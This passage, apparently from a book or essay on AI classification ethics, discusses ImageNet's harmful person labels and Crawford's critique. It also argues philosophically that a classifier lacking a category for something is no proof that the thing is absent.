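Names can also cause harm. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of the tests described earlier, once sorted pictures of people into classes that included racist and sexist insults. Its creators later removed about 56% of the categories for people. *Ethics and AI Classification* (Brown, 2025) examines an argument by Kate Crawford, a critic of such systems, that removing the worst labels leaves the main problem in place. Crawford points out that ImageNet also had separate classes for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks.

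Brown finds Crawford undecided about whether better design could solve the problem or whether every classification distorts what it covers. The professor example supports a narrower conclusion. No photograph shows a person's academic rank, so a classifier should not have those two classes, however carefully its designers choose the pictures. A face is visible in a photograph, so more varied training data can improve a face detector. Leaving people out of a category does harm when the category makes sense for the task, but so does including them in one that the data cannot support.

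A short list of categories is easier to defend if the consequences of fitting none of them are mild. A form with three options may treat people better than one with fifty if people who fit none of the three promptly get a human review, while those who fit none of the fifty are automatically rejected.

### From "no category" to "not there"

The inference "the system has no category for this, so it is not there" requires the premise that everything that exists falls under one of this system's own categories. Even the claim that things exist only under a category is too weak, because a dog falls under the category "dog" whether or not a particular classifier has it. If the stronger premise were true, dogs would come into existence when the developers added a class for them, and an animal standing in front of two cars with different software could both exist and not exist. Neither Kant nor Putnam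 held such a view.

If we can single things out only under a category, a system that lacks the right one may be unable to count objects or to recognise the same object later. This limits what the system can do, but the object still exists. The limit may be smaller than it seems, because a system can often use a general concept such as "physical object" in place of a more specific one.

The claim about institutions supports the inference when the thing is a status. If no authority recognises anyone as president, there is no president. Even then, a missing record is not the same as missing recognition. A clerk who accidentally deletes the entry for a driving licence has not cancelled the licence. A person who lacks a status also still exists, so a clinic would be wrong to conclude that a patient without a registration number is not in the waiting room.

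A missing label can still be evidence that nothing is there, as in the earlier calculation for a cluster of lidar points. Whether it is evidence depends on the detector's error rates, not on any general connection between categories and existence.
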